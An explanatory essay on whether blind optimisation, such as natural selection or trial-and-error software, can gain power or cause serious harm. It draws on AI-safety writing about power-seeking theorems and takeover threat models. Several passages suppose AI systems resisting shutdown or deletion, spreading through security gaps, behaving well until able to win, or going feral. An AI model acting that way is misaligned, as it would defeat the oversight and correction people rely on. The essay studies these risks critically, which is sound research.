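# Can optimisation without intelligence gain power or cause serious harm?

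## What optimisation without intelligence is

Optimisation without intelligence is the steady movement of a system towards states that score well on some measure, when nothing in the system understands the measure or foresees the result. Natural selection is the best-known case. It produced eyes, wings and drug-resistant bacteria without planning any of them. Trial-and-error learning programs work in a similar way, and so does the simplest software that ranks posts by how many people click on them. Biologists and philosophers have long studied such processes. Researchers in AI safety, who study how to keep AI systems from doing harm, took up the subject to learn what would make a powerful machine dangerous, and whether the ability to reach unlikely outcomes is enough or the machine must also foresee them.

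### Optimisation processes

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) broadly defines an optimising system as a whole system that tends to move from a large set of starting states, the "basin of attraction", into a much smaller set of target states, even when something knocks it off course. A ball in a valley qualifies because it ends up at the bottom wherever on the slopes it is dropped, even if it is pushed while it rolls. Billiard balls don't qualify, because moving one mid-shot changes where they all come to rest. A rock on a beach doesn't qualify either, because it only stays as it is.

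Flint's worked example is a short program that finds the square root of two. The program holds a current guess, x, and scores its error as (x² − 2)², which is zero when the guess is right. At each step it computes the slope of that error, 4x(x² − 2), and subtracts a thousandth of the slope from x. From a first guess of 1 the slope is −4, so the next guess is 1.004, and the guesses rise slowly towards 1.414. If someone overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running, it comes back down to the same answer. Most software would crash or print nonsense if its data were changed like this. Not every first guess works, although Flint writes that it can be any number whatsoever. A first guess of −1 leads to −1.414, and one beyond about 22.4 in either direction overshoots by more at every step and never settles.

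Optimisation in this sense doesn't require a mind. A tree that loses its whole trunk can sprout a new one and grow back towards full size, yet the tree can't be divided into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. Flint also treats optimisation as a matter of degree. If a robot in the valley has the job of getting the ball to the bottom, the ball will get past a barrier that would have stopped it under gravity alone. But the robot also adds a weakness, because one flipped bit in its code may disable it or make it send the ball uphill.

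Several definitions of optimisation have been proposed. Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents, states in its wiki page *Defining optimization* that there is no accepted formal definition. A looser definition is enough for most purposes: an optimisation process reliably moves a system from many starting points towards states that rank high on some measure.

### Strength in bits

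Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, described a way to put a number on the strength of such a process in *Optimization* (2008). Take all the states the system could be in and rank them by the measure. Count the states at least as good as the one the process reached, and divide by the total. The smaller that fraction, the harder the target is to hit by chance. Taking a logarithm turns the fraction into bits:

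bits = log₂ (all states ÷ states at least as good as the one reached)

Ten switches, each on or off, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings. If exactly one setting opens a lock, finding that setting counts as 10 bits of optimisation, because it is the best 1 in 1,024. Finding a setting in the best half counts as 1 bit, and finding one in the best millionth counts as about 20 bits.

The number of bits depends on what would have happened anyway. If springs push every switch into the right position, opening the lock is no achievement. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such measures, makes this explicit by assuming a default probability for each outcome. Someone who sets the switches by tossing coins still has one chance in 1,024 of scoring 10 bits by luck, so a single good result proves little. This is why reliability belongs in the definition.

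The measure also leaves out the resources a process uses. A reader of *Optimization* objected that a program which tries every possibility would usually come out best. Yudkowsky accounts for resources in his definition of intelligence, which in that essay is *efficient* optimisation, the strength of a process relative to the resources it uses. By that standard, natural selection is powerful but stupid, because it took billions of years and a planet full of organisms to produce results that engineers come close to with far less. So a process can score a great many bits with very little intelligence.

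Yudkowsky also argued that an AI with only a weak ability to steer the future could neither help nor harm humanity much. This is plausible for outcomes that are hard to reach, but less obvious for ruin, because broken states tend to outnumber working ones. Opening the lock takes 10 bits, while spoiling a combination that someone has already set takes about a thousandth of a bit, since any of the other 1,023 settings will do. We would need to measure how easily real systems break in this way, because we can't work it out from the arithmetic alone.

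### Chance, repetition and foresight

Measuring optimisation in bits shows how far a process got, but not how it got there. In 2019, the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes drew a distinction based on how, in the discussion under his essay about safe question-answering machines, *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*. (Byrnes later replaced the essay with *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* and then lost enthusiasm for the approach, but the distinction does not depend on it.) Byrnes asks how often a thing acts in a way that leads to a good result by some fixed standard. A rock does so no more often than chance. Bacteria do no better than chance at first, but they tend to repeat whatever works once they have stumbled on it. A person can think ahead, and so beats chance from the first attempt.

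On this account, bacteria form a blind optimiser, an optimisation process that tries variations and keeps what scores well without predicting consequences. A person is a planning optimiser, which uses a model of the world to choose actions by their predicted consequences. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) describes the usual kind of world model as one that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A planner can use such predictions to compare actions it has never taken and pick one, while a blind optimiser has to try an action to find out how well it scores.

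The psychologist Donald Campbell introduced the phrase "blind variation and selective retention", which Principia Cybernetica Web's *Blind Variation and Selective Retention* uses as a summary of Darwinian evolution. Bickhard and Campbell (2003), in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, apply the idea well beyond biology. For example, gravel collects at the edges of a road because passing tyres keep disturbing the stones that lie anywhere else, although no stone has any bias towards the edge. They argue that when a process regularly fits some requirement, the explanation can only be luck or selection, and luck almost never explains a regularity. The argument also covers processes guided by a designer, because the designer's know-how must have come from earlier selection. If that is right, foresight is itself a product of blind optimisation. But they apply selection to nearly everything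 orderly, down to the formation of atoms, and a concept that broad gives little help in telling a dangerous process from a harmless one.

Natural selection is the clearest example of optimisation without intelligence. The biologist T. Ryan Gregory, in *Understanding Natural Selection* (2009), describes it as a two-step process. Copying errors in DNA create new variants, and the odds of any particular error do not depend on whether it would help. Carriers of each variant then leave more or fewer offspring depending on its effects. Any improvement occurs in the population, since no single organism evolves. Selection also cannot favour a trait because it may become useful one day, so a variant that reduces its carriers' reproduction now becomes rarer, even if it could have led to something useful later.

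An ordinary thermostat follows a fixed rule that its designers planned, so it is neither a blind optimiser nor a planning one. The house and thermostat together are an optimisation process, because the room returns to the set temperature after someone opens a window. But the thermostat only compares the temperature with the setting. It doesn't try things out or make predictions, and, as *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) observes, it cannot revise what it does. It does the right thing on its first day, which looks like foresight by Byrnes's test, but that foresight came from its designers. *Discovering Agents* (2022) illustrates this with a heater that someone alters so that it cools the room. The thermostat would carry on as before and make a cold room colder, whereas designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat.

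A thermostat can be a fixed rule, a blind optimiser or a planner, so the label has to depend on the process inside it and not on the kind of object. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a thermostat that starts by switching the heater on and off at random and, over many rounds of trial, error and reward, learns to heat the room when it is below 70°F. It is a blind optimiser while it is learning and a fixed rule afterwards. *EcoNet* (2025) simulated a thermostat that is a planner, because it had to learn how its house warms and cools and used this knowledge to choose what to do. By day 40 it held the temperature as well as a version that had the right model from the start.

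The simplest click-maximising program is a blind optimiser. It shows each post to a few people, counts the clicks, and shows the most-clicked posts to more people. Clicks are its proxy, meaning the measurable quantity that a process optimises in place of what people care about. More elaborate ranking software has very short-range foresight, because it predicts how likely a particular reader is to click on a post before showing it. Suppose that showing readers angry posts for a year would make them angrier and so more likely to click. A model that predicts only the next click doesn't predict this effect, so the program could arrive at the strategy only by chance.

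A chess engine plans, sometimes many moves ahead, but Byrnes sees little to worry about in one. It can plan only with what its model contains, which is a board, pieces and legal moves. The model does not include the computer, the power supply or the person who might close the program, so the engine never considers cutting off a rival's electricity, even though that would win games.

Blind optimisation has no such border. If engineers keep whichever version of an engine wins most often, and one version wins because a fault in it slows down the opponent's machine, they will keep that version even though no one intended the effect. Byrnes grants that repeating what works always runs through the real world, with or without a model, but he thinks it is much easier to keep under control than planning. Gordon Worley disputed that judgement in the same discussion.

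### Random change keeps nothing

A random change, or blind perturbation, alters a system without regard to the effect, while a directed change is one that a person or process picks for its effect. A blind optimiser uses random changes, but its strength comes from keeping some and discarding others. Much confusion on this subject comes from treating a blind optimiser as a source of randomness.

Richard Dawkins showed how much it matters to keep the better variants with a small program in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). The program's target is the line "Methinks it is like a weasel", which has 28 characters, counting spaces. With 26 letters and a space to choose from, there are 27²⁸ possible strings, about 10⁴⁰, so hitting the line exactly takes 133 bits of optimisation. A computer that typed whole strings at random would need far longer than the universe has existed. Dawkins's program instead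 copied a random string many times with occasional errors, kept the copy that most resembled the target, and started again from that copy. In the run Dawkins printed, it reached the target in 43 generations. As Dawkins acknowledged, the program compares each string with a distant goal, which natural selection doesn't have, so in this respect the demonstration makes evolution look more effective than it is.

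People sometimes wrongly judge natural selection by what random change can do, or random change by what natural selection can do. Failing to get a rabbit by shaking a box of atoms shows nothing about natural selection, which is the flaw Yudkowsky finds in a familiar creationist argument. Similarly, what natural selection has built is very little evidence of what stray radiation does to a computer chip.

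The difference between random change and blind optimisation is clearest in a tuned system, one that selection or capable designers have already brought close to the best state on some measure. Gregory notes that most mutations have no effect on survival or reproduction, and that most of the rest are harmful because there are many more ways to make things worse than better. Random change in a tuned system should therefore mostly have no effect or do damage. A blind optimiser working on the same system would discard most of the harmful changes and build on the rare improvements. But it would select changes by its own measure, and if that measure is a poor proxy for what people want, the changes it keeps may be the ones people would most want removed.

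### Power and harm

The word "power" has two meanings in this debate. Power as options is the range of future outcomes that a system can still bring about. A chess player with a queen has more options than one with only a king, and a program has more while it is running than after someone switches it off. Researchers have defined this idea formally and proved theorems about it. Power over people is control of resources or decisions that persists even when people try to take it back. A thermostat controls a building's temperature but lacks this kind of power, because anyone can overrule it. Software that chooses what millions of people read has far more influence, but it also lacks power over people if its owner can easily switch it off, though the owner may have such power. A weed comes closer to having it, because it returns every spring despite the farmer's efforts.

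Optimisation strength is also different from power. One of the first commenters on Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) asked what separates intelligence from wealth and power, since those also let people achieve unlikely goals. Part of the answer is that bits measure a result that has been achieved, while power is the range of options available. A program that opens the ten-switch lock has scored 10 bits but may own nothing, while a rich person who never acts has many options but no result to measure.

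Serious harm means many deaths or very large economic loss. Extinction and the permanent loss of human control are a separate category because people do not recover from them. Flint describes an existential catastrophe as pushing life on Earth out of its basin of attraction, the set of states from which it would return to its old course. A pandemic, by contrast, can kill millions and still leave a population that grows back. Flint's description doesn't fully capture human extinction, since humans could die out while the rest of life stayed well inside the basin, so it is safer to name human extinction explicitly.

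The two main questions are whether a blind optimiser can do serious harm and whether it can gain power over people and keep it. It might well do harm without ever holding power, because a single bad outcome that nobody stops in time can be enough. To hold power, it would have to keep succeeding against people who notice what is happening, think ahead and change their tactics, and it can respond to a new tactic only by trying variations until one happens to work.

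## Arguments over whether search without foresight can take power

Steve Byrnes's argument that planning is the dangerous kind of optimisation depends on how many steps a program must take to gain power. In the discussion under *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Byrnes considers a program that tries to maximise the number in one memory slot. In the classic disaster story, the program writes the biggest possible number into the slot, seizes its building and the power grid so that nobody can switch it off, then builds bigger memory chips and designs killer nanomachines. These steps all take place in the physical world, and Byrnes thinks it astronomically unlikely that a program would hit on any of them by chance. A program that could model the world might work them out in advance.

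The bacteria in Byrnes's own classification don't plan, yet they do better than chance because they repeat what has worked. His argument overlooks this important case because it equates the absence of planning with chance. Byrnes challenged Gordon Worley to show how much repetition can achieve. He asked Worley to describe a global catastrophe that today's software couldn't cause, brought about by a program that optimises something but never searches a model of the world for ways to reach a goal.

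### The 0-optimizer

Worley's answer was the "0-optimizer", a program whose only purpose is to have lots of zeros in memory. It can only read and write memory. It sets all its own memory to zero, then keeps trying things until it happens to hit a security gap in the operating system and starts zeroing memory that belongs to other programs. Later it happens to use the network connection and finds a way to get replies full of zeros. This is in effect a denial-of-service attack, swamping other computers with requests. The attack grows until it takes down the internet and then all radio communication, and it ends in radiation strong enough to kill all life on Earth. Worley concedes that the story takes a lot of luck, but replies that evolution is just as simple and has had plenty of luck.

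The story is worth checking step by step, because a blind optimiser repeats only what raises its score.

The program raises its score immediately by zeroing its own memory. If the score counts only that memory, the program cannot then raise it any further. Worley calls the program "hungry" at this point, which makes sense only if the score counts zeros anywhere within reach.

With that wider score, breaking into other memory raises the score as soon as it works. However, an operating system normally shuts down a program that tries to write where it shouldn't, so most failed attempts end the search unless something restarts it. A successful attempt can also crash the machine, because some of the 1s within reach are part of the program's own instructions or the operating system. Wiping either raises the score for an instant before the crash. Worley allows for this by giving the program "some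 luck", but the fatal move raises the score just as much as the safe ones.

The network step has a different problem. If the memory is already full of zeros, a reply full of zeros adds nothing. Composing the request even lowers the score slightly, because a request can't consist entirely of zeros. The score has to change again, this time to count zeros received.

Once it does, flooding the network becomes quite plausible. More requests bring more zeros, and a program that repeats whatever brings the most will soon send as many requests as it can. But a denial-of-service attack succeeds when the target stops answering, and a server that has stopped answering sends no zeros. The program would do best by keeping servers very busy without making them stop answering. This could still ruin the service for everyone else and cost a lot of money, until network operators blocked the machine or unplugged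 it.

The program would gain no zeros from the final steps towards killing all life. Jamming radio links would cut off part of its supply of zeros. Strong radiation flips stored bits at random, and in a memory full of zeros every flip produces a one. The world's existing transmitters couldn't kill all life, so the program would also have to get new equipment built, and half-built equipment brings in no zeros.

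So the 0-optimizer does no more than clog a network, and it does that only because its score changes twice along the way. This doesn't meet Byrnes's challenge, since ordinary software can already clog one.

Worley's choice of score is part of the problem with the story, because power isn't much use for collecting zeros. The story would be more plausible if the score were the number of running copies. Each copy on another machine would raise the score at once, and a variant that survived its owner's attempt to delete it would also score higher. Worley also recalled a real program that learned to beat its competitors by claiming so much memory that they ran out. It had no information about other programs on the machine and didn't need any, because claiming memory led directly to winning.

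### Steps that pay and steps that don't

Whether search without foresight can reach power depends heavily on whether the intermediate steps are rewarded. Suppose reaching some form of power takes ten steps, and a random try finds the next step once in 1,000 attempts. If every step is rewarded, the process keeps each one as it finds it, so it needs about 1,000 tries per step, or 10,000 in all. If only the last step is rewarded, nothing preserves the first nine, so all ten must turn up together in a single try. The chance of that is 1 in 1,000¹⁰, so it takes about 10³⁰ tries.

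In intermediate cases, a stretch of *k* steps in which only the last one is rewarded takes about 1,000ᵏ tries, and the total number of tries is the sum over all the stretches.

| Steps that pay | Tries needed | Time at a million tries per second |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 10 × 1,000 = 10⁴ | a hundredth of a second |
| Every second step | 5 × 1,000² = 5 × 10⁶ | 5 seconds |
| Every fifth step | 2 × 1,000⁵ = 2 × 10¹⁵ | about 63 years |
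| Only the tenth | 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ | about 3 × 10¹⁶ years |

The last figure is more than two million times the age of the universe. All four processes reach the same place and score the same 100 bits of optimisation, so the number of bits doesn't show whether a blind process could have got there. That depends largely on the longest run of steps without a reward. The arithmetic assumes a single route. If a million different ten-step routes led to power, the worst case would fall to 10²⁴ tries, still far too many to be practical.

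Most of evolution's successes are of the kind in the top rows. An eye can develop through a series of small changes because seeing slightly better is already useful. Evolution can fail when an intermediate step isn't useful. Yudkowsky's essay *An Alien God* (2007) gives the example of the human retina, which is built backwards, with the nerves running in front of the light-sensitive cells and leaving a blind spot where they exit. Other animals have retinas that face the right way, and a human engineer would redesign ours. But no single mutation can turn the cells round and reroute the nerves at the same time, and an animal with only half the change is blind. Worley is right that blind search can produce astonishing results, but that doesn't mean it can produce any particular result, even an obviously better one.

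*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) came close to testing this arithmetic directly. In its experiments, populations of small self-copying programs mutated and competed for processing time, and programs could get more of it by performing logic tasks. The hardest task was to compare two strings of 32 bits and mark every position where they matched. It evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler tasks were also rewarded, but in none of 50 when it was the only task rewarded, although those populations tried more variants (about 21 million each on average, compared with 12 million). No particular simpler task was essential, since about a third of populations still evolved the hardest one when the researchers stopped rewarding one or two of the others.

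The experiment also showed that the arithmetic is a little too strict. In 3 of the 23 successful populations, the first program to perform the hardest task relied on a mutation from the step before that had been harmful when it appeared. A damaged variant can sometimes survive until the next change makes it useful, so blind search can get through a short harmful stage. But the researchers had set up a ladder of rewards that rose with difficulty. They defend this on the grounds that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages, which is a fair defence when the aim is to explain how eyes evolved. Nobody has set up a similar ladder leading to control of a power grid, although some intermediate steps, such as gaining money or making extra copies, do bring rewards.

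Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014), in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, proved a related result for genetic sequences. If a population must find a region of working sequences and nothing outside the region guides it, the expected time grows exponentially with sequence length, unless the region is enormous. This is because DNA has four letters, so a random sequence differs from any given target at about three-quarters of its positions, and a population that starts closer than that tends to drift away. Running many searches in parallel doesn't help if they all start far from the target.

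Starting close to the target, again and again, does help. Gene duplication can do this because it keeps producing spare copies of a gene that already does something similar. A sequence of 1,000 letters has 3,000 possible single-letter changes. If the sequence is two particular changes short of a new function, a new copy will get both in its first two mutations about once in 4.5 million attempts. A flask of bacteria holds far more cells than that, so one copy can succeed even though most fail.

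The starting point therefore matters as much as the search. A virus that is two mutations away from spreading between people has already completed most of the necessary steps, and so has a program with passwords and a bank account. People often take these early steps for them. Another participant in the discussion of *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* pointed out that the powerful systems we build won't be random picks from all possible programs, because people can make money from systems that act on the real world.

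### Resisting clean-up

A process that has found all the steps to gaining power may still lose it, because people will try to stop it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) makes this point central to the case for worrying about AI. An AI agent that sought power would actively resist efforts to contain it, possibly with more intelligence than the people working against it, whereas nuclear contamination is hard to contain and clean up but offers no such resistance. Carlsmith accepts that systems that don't seek power could do a lot of harm. But the power they already have limits that harm, and they won't fight to keep it, so it is harder to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem before it threatened humanity's future.

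The ten-step example shows how much opposition matters. If every step brings a gain, but each try is as likely to get the process shut down for good as it is to find the next step, the process completes all ten steps about once in 1,024 runs. If shutdown is ten times as likely as progress, the odds fall to about 1 in 26 billion. With a thousand independent copies, each as likely to progress as to be shut down at every step, there is a better than even chance that at least one completes all ten. In practice the copies wouldn't be independent, because people who had caught one would know what to look for in the others.

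Carlsmith's contrast leaves out things that spread and adapt without trying. He writes in a footnote that pathogens, computer viruses and grey goo are a closer analogy than contamination but still lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence. This is true, but unlike contamination, they can become harder to clean up as a result of the clean-up itself. If removing the topsoil gets rid of radioactive caesium this year, it will work next year too, but an antibiotic that works this year may fail next year because it kills the vulnerable bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply.

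Bacterial evolution can't prepare for a treatment that nobody has used yet, except by luck. A planner could, and it could also behave well until it was in a position to win, whereas bacteria can't hide their resistance until the right moment. This lack of foresight gives people an advantage over blind processes, but only if they have time to use it. Carlsmith's reassurance depends on people noticing and correcting the problem, which is much harder if the harm is complete within days.

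### Grey goo

Grey goo is an imagined swarm of self-copying machines that turns everything on Earth into more of itself. If grey goo is possible, something without foresight could cause extinction. One argument against this, made in an online essay, is that grey goo would need AI to succeed.

The argument begins with what a self-copying machine needs. It must have energy, a way to move around and some way of deciding what to do, even if that is only an instruction to go straight ahead. It must also identify the elements near it, dig them up, refine them, make and assemble parts, and copy its own blueprint. Most of these abilities have existed separately since the mid-twentieth century, but a machine that combined them would be easy to defeat if it were stupid. People could pick it up and scrap it. It would also run out of materials, because a metal machine can't copy itself where there is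 no metal, and finding substitutes would take complicated choices.

The author thinks the real danger is copying errors. In the author's example, a machine has instructions to move one kilometre west, build a copy and repeat. A cosmic ray deletes the "k" in "km", so the machine starts leaving a copy every metre and multiplies a thousand times as fast as the others. Another machine has a badly made compass and leads its descendants north, possibly towards a town. Given enough time, such errors could produce machines with complex adaptations and eventually intelligence, as they did in living things. The author concludes that grey goo is a less plausible form of the problem of uncontrolled AI.

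Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that engineers could make copying errors extremely rare, for example by encrypting the blueprint so that a single wrong bit would scramble all of it. Such a machine would never evolve, so it would be a fixed rule that makes copies, not a blind optimiser. It couldn't become intelligent in the way the author described, but it still wouldn't be safe, because a fixed rule can spread.

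Another reader argued that a replicator doesn't have to be able to eat everything. One that needed only carbon dioxide and water could get both from the air and the sea, and it wouldn't need AI. Someone might make it by modifying a simple bacterium, for instance by adding the ability to take nitrogen from the air. If an airborne mould of this kind used up the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, the planet would freeze, and hiding indoors wouldn't help for long. The chemistry is harder than this suggests, because a modified bacterium would still need phosphorus for its DNA, and nutrient shortages already limit the growth of algae, which also live on carbon dioxide and water. But the objection still succeeds against the original argument, because the organism wouldn't need to make decisions.

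Other readers pointed to existing examples. Covid did serious harm without excavating or refining anything. Most computer viruses aren't intelligent either. Their designers may have thought hard about security holes, but the virus enters the same text into every box it finds. Neither kind of virus had to outwit anyone. The computer virus does depend on foresight, because a person planned its method in advance, while Covid's abilities came from natural selection.

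In response, the author narrowed the claim considerably, arguing that self-copying machines could be a catastrophe but couldn't cause human extinction without AI. To cause extinction, the author argued, the machines would have to beat humanity permanently in a competition for vital resources, which would mean outsmarting people in some sense. The author now accepts that serious harm can happen without foresight, and disputes only that extinction can.

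Even the weaker claim is open to doubt, because a machine may not need to outsmart people if it multiplies faster than they can respond. One reader described an artificial ant with a poisonous bite that builds a copy of itself every hour from wood, plastic or flesh. It hides in dark corners and sends some of its copies elsewhere. Its designer is malicious, but the ant only follows a program. Almost everyone might die within a few days of the first sign of trouble, which is too little time to invent a defence.

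The arithmetic of doubling partly supports this. A one-milligram machine that doubled every hour would match the mass of all life on Earth in about three days. But some bacteria can double even faster, and they haven't taken over the planet in billions of years, because they run out of food, other organisms eat them, and most of the world's material is nowhere near them. The designer of the ant would have to overcome all these limits at once. As the same reader noted, living things may not be close to what physics allows, so their record can't rule out a better design. But it does suggest that a blind process is unlikely to find one soon.

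### When blind search produces a planner

A process without foresight can also lead to power by producing something that has foresight. Natural selection did this with humans, and gradient descent, the method that trains most AI models, may be doing it again. Like Flint's square-root program, gradient descent follows the slope of an error instead of trying changes at random, but it calculates only the next small step and doesn't predict what the finished model will do in the world.

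Byrnes and his critics come close to agreeing. In the discussion, he divides AI development into the engineer, the training procedure and the resulting model. He considers the first two manageable and worries only about the model. The commenter he was answering had a similar concern about evolution, saying that it is simple and well understood but unsafe to run for too long, because it produced humans.

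Recent studies have found planning inside networks that weren't designed to plan. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. The game is a good test of planning because the player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The training was "model-free", meaning the network learned from rewards without a built-in model of the game or a built-in planning procedure. The researchers found that it still learned to form plans internally, using its representations of where the boxes would go to predict the long-term effects of its actions.

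Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism in another Sokoban network with model-free training. Certain groups of values inside the network store future moves. A high value at one square means that a box there will later move in a particular direction. The connections between these groups encode how each move changes a position, so the network learned part of a model of the game even though its training process had none.

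These plans cover only boxes and walls, so, like a chess engine's, they pose no threat outside the game. Engineers also chose the game, the reward and the design of the network, so the process was not entirely blind. But the studies do show that a training method without foresight can produce a network that plans, so calling the method a "blind optimiser" doesn't establish that the network is one too.

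A planner doesn't necessarily seek power, however, and whether blind processes tend to produce power-seeking planners is a separate dispute. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that they do. He said that natural selection needs only variation, inheritance, and differences in how well the variants survive and reproduce, and that AI systems in a competitive market meet all three conditions. Because natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, he concluded that we should expect selfish AI.

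Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dog breeding meets the same three conditions and has produced many breeds that are meek and obedient. In the wild, an animal that looks after itself usually leaves more offspring, so selfishness spreads. Under domestication, breeders decide which animals reproduce, and an animal that bites people may leave no offspring. So far, humans decide which AI systems to develop, copy and release, which makes AI a domesticated technology on this account. Domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since some people breed fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for being lethal.

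The obvious objection is that competition may push companies to select for traits that none of them wants. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation and nuclear power, which became much safer despite competition. These examples are encouraging, but plane crashes are public and easy to trace to an airline, which customers and regulators then punish. Competition may do much less to remove a hidden fault that makes a product sell better. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to regulate, because it has many more uses and its inner workings are obscure. They answer that breeders managed for centuries without understanding genetics, although some of their crops turned out poisonous.

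A comment under *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* describes how selection could favour self-preservation even while people are in charge. Among many AI projects, some may happen to give answers that make their owners less likely to shut them down. After some years, most of the projects still running will be ones that tend to give such answers, even if nobody has noticed and the systems don't want to survive. Boudry and Friederich would expect designers to spot the trend and select against it, and they see no compelling reason to think that selfishness would build up unchecked over many generations. Their confidence is reasonable where designers test for the trait, but less so where designers measure only sales or user satisfaction.

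Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems "go feral" by copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money, blind selection could come to shape them, favouring those that best resist being switched off. Selection would also require variation. Most computer viruses copy themselves without mutating, so they don't evolve. And very intelligent systems that escaped human control might plan their own development instead of leaving it to selection. Boudry and Friederich expect blind selection to matter less as intelligence spreads, but this is not very reassuring if people can't control the intelligent systems.

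A blind process does not itself gain power over people by producing a planner that does. Natural selection made humans, but it doesn't control what we do. Birth rates have fallen in many countries as people became richer, which is the opposite of what selection favours, and humans now direct the breeding of many other species. In *An Alien God*, Yudkowsky is glad to have "a Creator I can outwit". Selection also isn't a single process that could hold power, because it acts separately in every population, improving foxes at catching rabbits and rabbits at escaping foxes. Worley suggested that evolution preserves itself and acquires resources, since it keeps filling the world with more things that evolve. But this growth is a by-product of organisms copying themselves, and it gives evolution no way to stop us from interfering.

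The danger to people is just as great whether we say the search or the planner it produces holds the power. This argument doesn't refute Byrnes's claim that planning is what makes a system hard to control, but it makes the claim less reassuring, because a search without foresight can produce a planner without anyone intending it. Natural selection took billions of years to produce one, while gradient descent has needed far less time, partly because the people who run it had already planned so much of the process.

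## What the power-seeking theorems say about simple decision rules

A blind process keeps whatever raises its score, so whether it moves towards power depends on the score. Some researchers have tried to avoid this dependence by counting how many possible scores would favour power. They start from an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom called instrumental convergence. Some things, such as staying alive or having money, help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals may all pursue them. For example, a robot that fetches coffee and one that makes paperclips both fail if someone switches them off.

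### Most goals favour keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) turned part of this idea into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used a standard model of a simple world, called a Markov decision process, which has a fixed number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action that leads to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function gives every state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible over time, where a discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards.

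They define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent would do from there, averaged over many reward functions R:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [best total reward from s − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent is already there and can't change it. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit. Suppose the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state for ever has a power of 1/2. Power increases with the agent's options. It is 2/3 with a choice of two final states and 3/4 with three, because the best of *n* such numbers averages *n*/(*n* + 1).

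The proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose an agent must permanently choose left or right, and everything it could do on the left has a matching copy on the right. If a reward function makes left the better choice, exchanging the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their matches makes right the better choice. Every reward function that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, so at least as many reward functions favour right as favour left. Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, so an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will avoid it for most reward functions.

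Even in this model, gaining power isn't always optimal. In one of the paper's examples, the action that leads to more power (3/4 compared with 2/3) is optimal for only a third of reward functions. Turner and colleagues also say they haven't proved that superintelligent AI will seek power. For simple optimisers, the bigger limitation is that the theorem covers only optimal policies, which trial and error rarely finds.

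### Retargetable rules

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption that decisions are optimal. They ask only whether changing a rule's settings can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. The settings, written θ, could be a reward function, a list of utilities (numbers for how good each outcome is) or the position of a dial. Let A be a small set of outcomes and B a larger one, and let p(B | θ) be the probability that the rule leads to an outcome in B with settings θ.

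The *orbit* of θ is the set of all arrangements of its values. If θ consists of three different utilities, its orbit has six members.

A rule favours B *for most settings*, by a factor of *n*, if this holds in every orbit:

(arrangements where B is likelier than A) ≥ *n* × (arrangements where A is likelier than B)

Ties count for neither side.

A rule is *retargetable* from A to B in *n* ways if there are *n* shuffles, φ₁ to φₙ, that each turn a preference for A into a preference for B:

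if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(B | φᵢ·θ) > p(A | φᵢ·θ) for every *i*

Different shuffles must also never produce the same arrangement. The theorem is that if a rule is retargetable in *n* ways, at least *n* times as many arrangements favour B as favour A. The proof matches each arrangement that favours A with *n* arrangements that favour B, without using any of them twice.

Turner and Tadepalli's main example is the video game Pac-Man, cut down to a single choice. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can finish with a cherry or an apple. So A contains only death, and B contains the two fruits. Give the three outcomes utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in every possible order, and let the rule pick the highest:

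| Death | Cherry | Apple | Rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Pac-Man survives in four of the six cases. Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry turns the top row into the third, and swapping those of death and the apple turns it into the last. The same two swaps turn the second row into the fourth and fifth. The rule is therefore retargetable in two ways, and the cases where Pac-Man survives outnumber those where he dies by two to one.

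A rule that picks the *lowest* utility also leads to survival in four of the six arrangements. A crude blind optimiser draws two outcomes at random, possibly the same one twice, and keeps the better. Its chance of death is five in nine when death has the highest utility, three in nine when death is in the middle and one in nine when death is lowest, so survival is more likely in four arrangements. A rule that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 guarantees survival in two arrangements and gives an even chance in the other four. It still meets the definition because death is never more likely than survival, so "for most settings" can mean very little when there are many ties.

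A uniformly random chooser survives two times out of three, whatever the utilities are. It meets the condition trivially, because the condition applies only to arrangements in which the rule favours death, and no arrangement makes a random chooser favour death.

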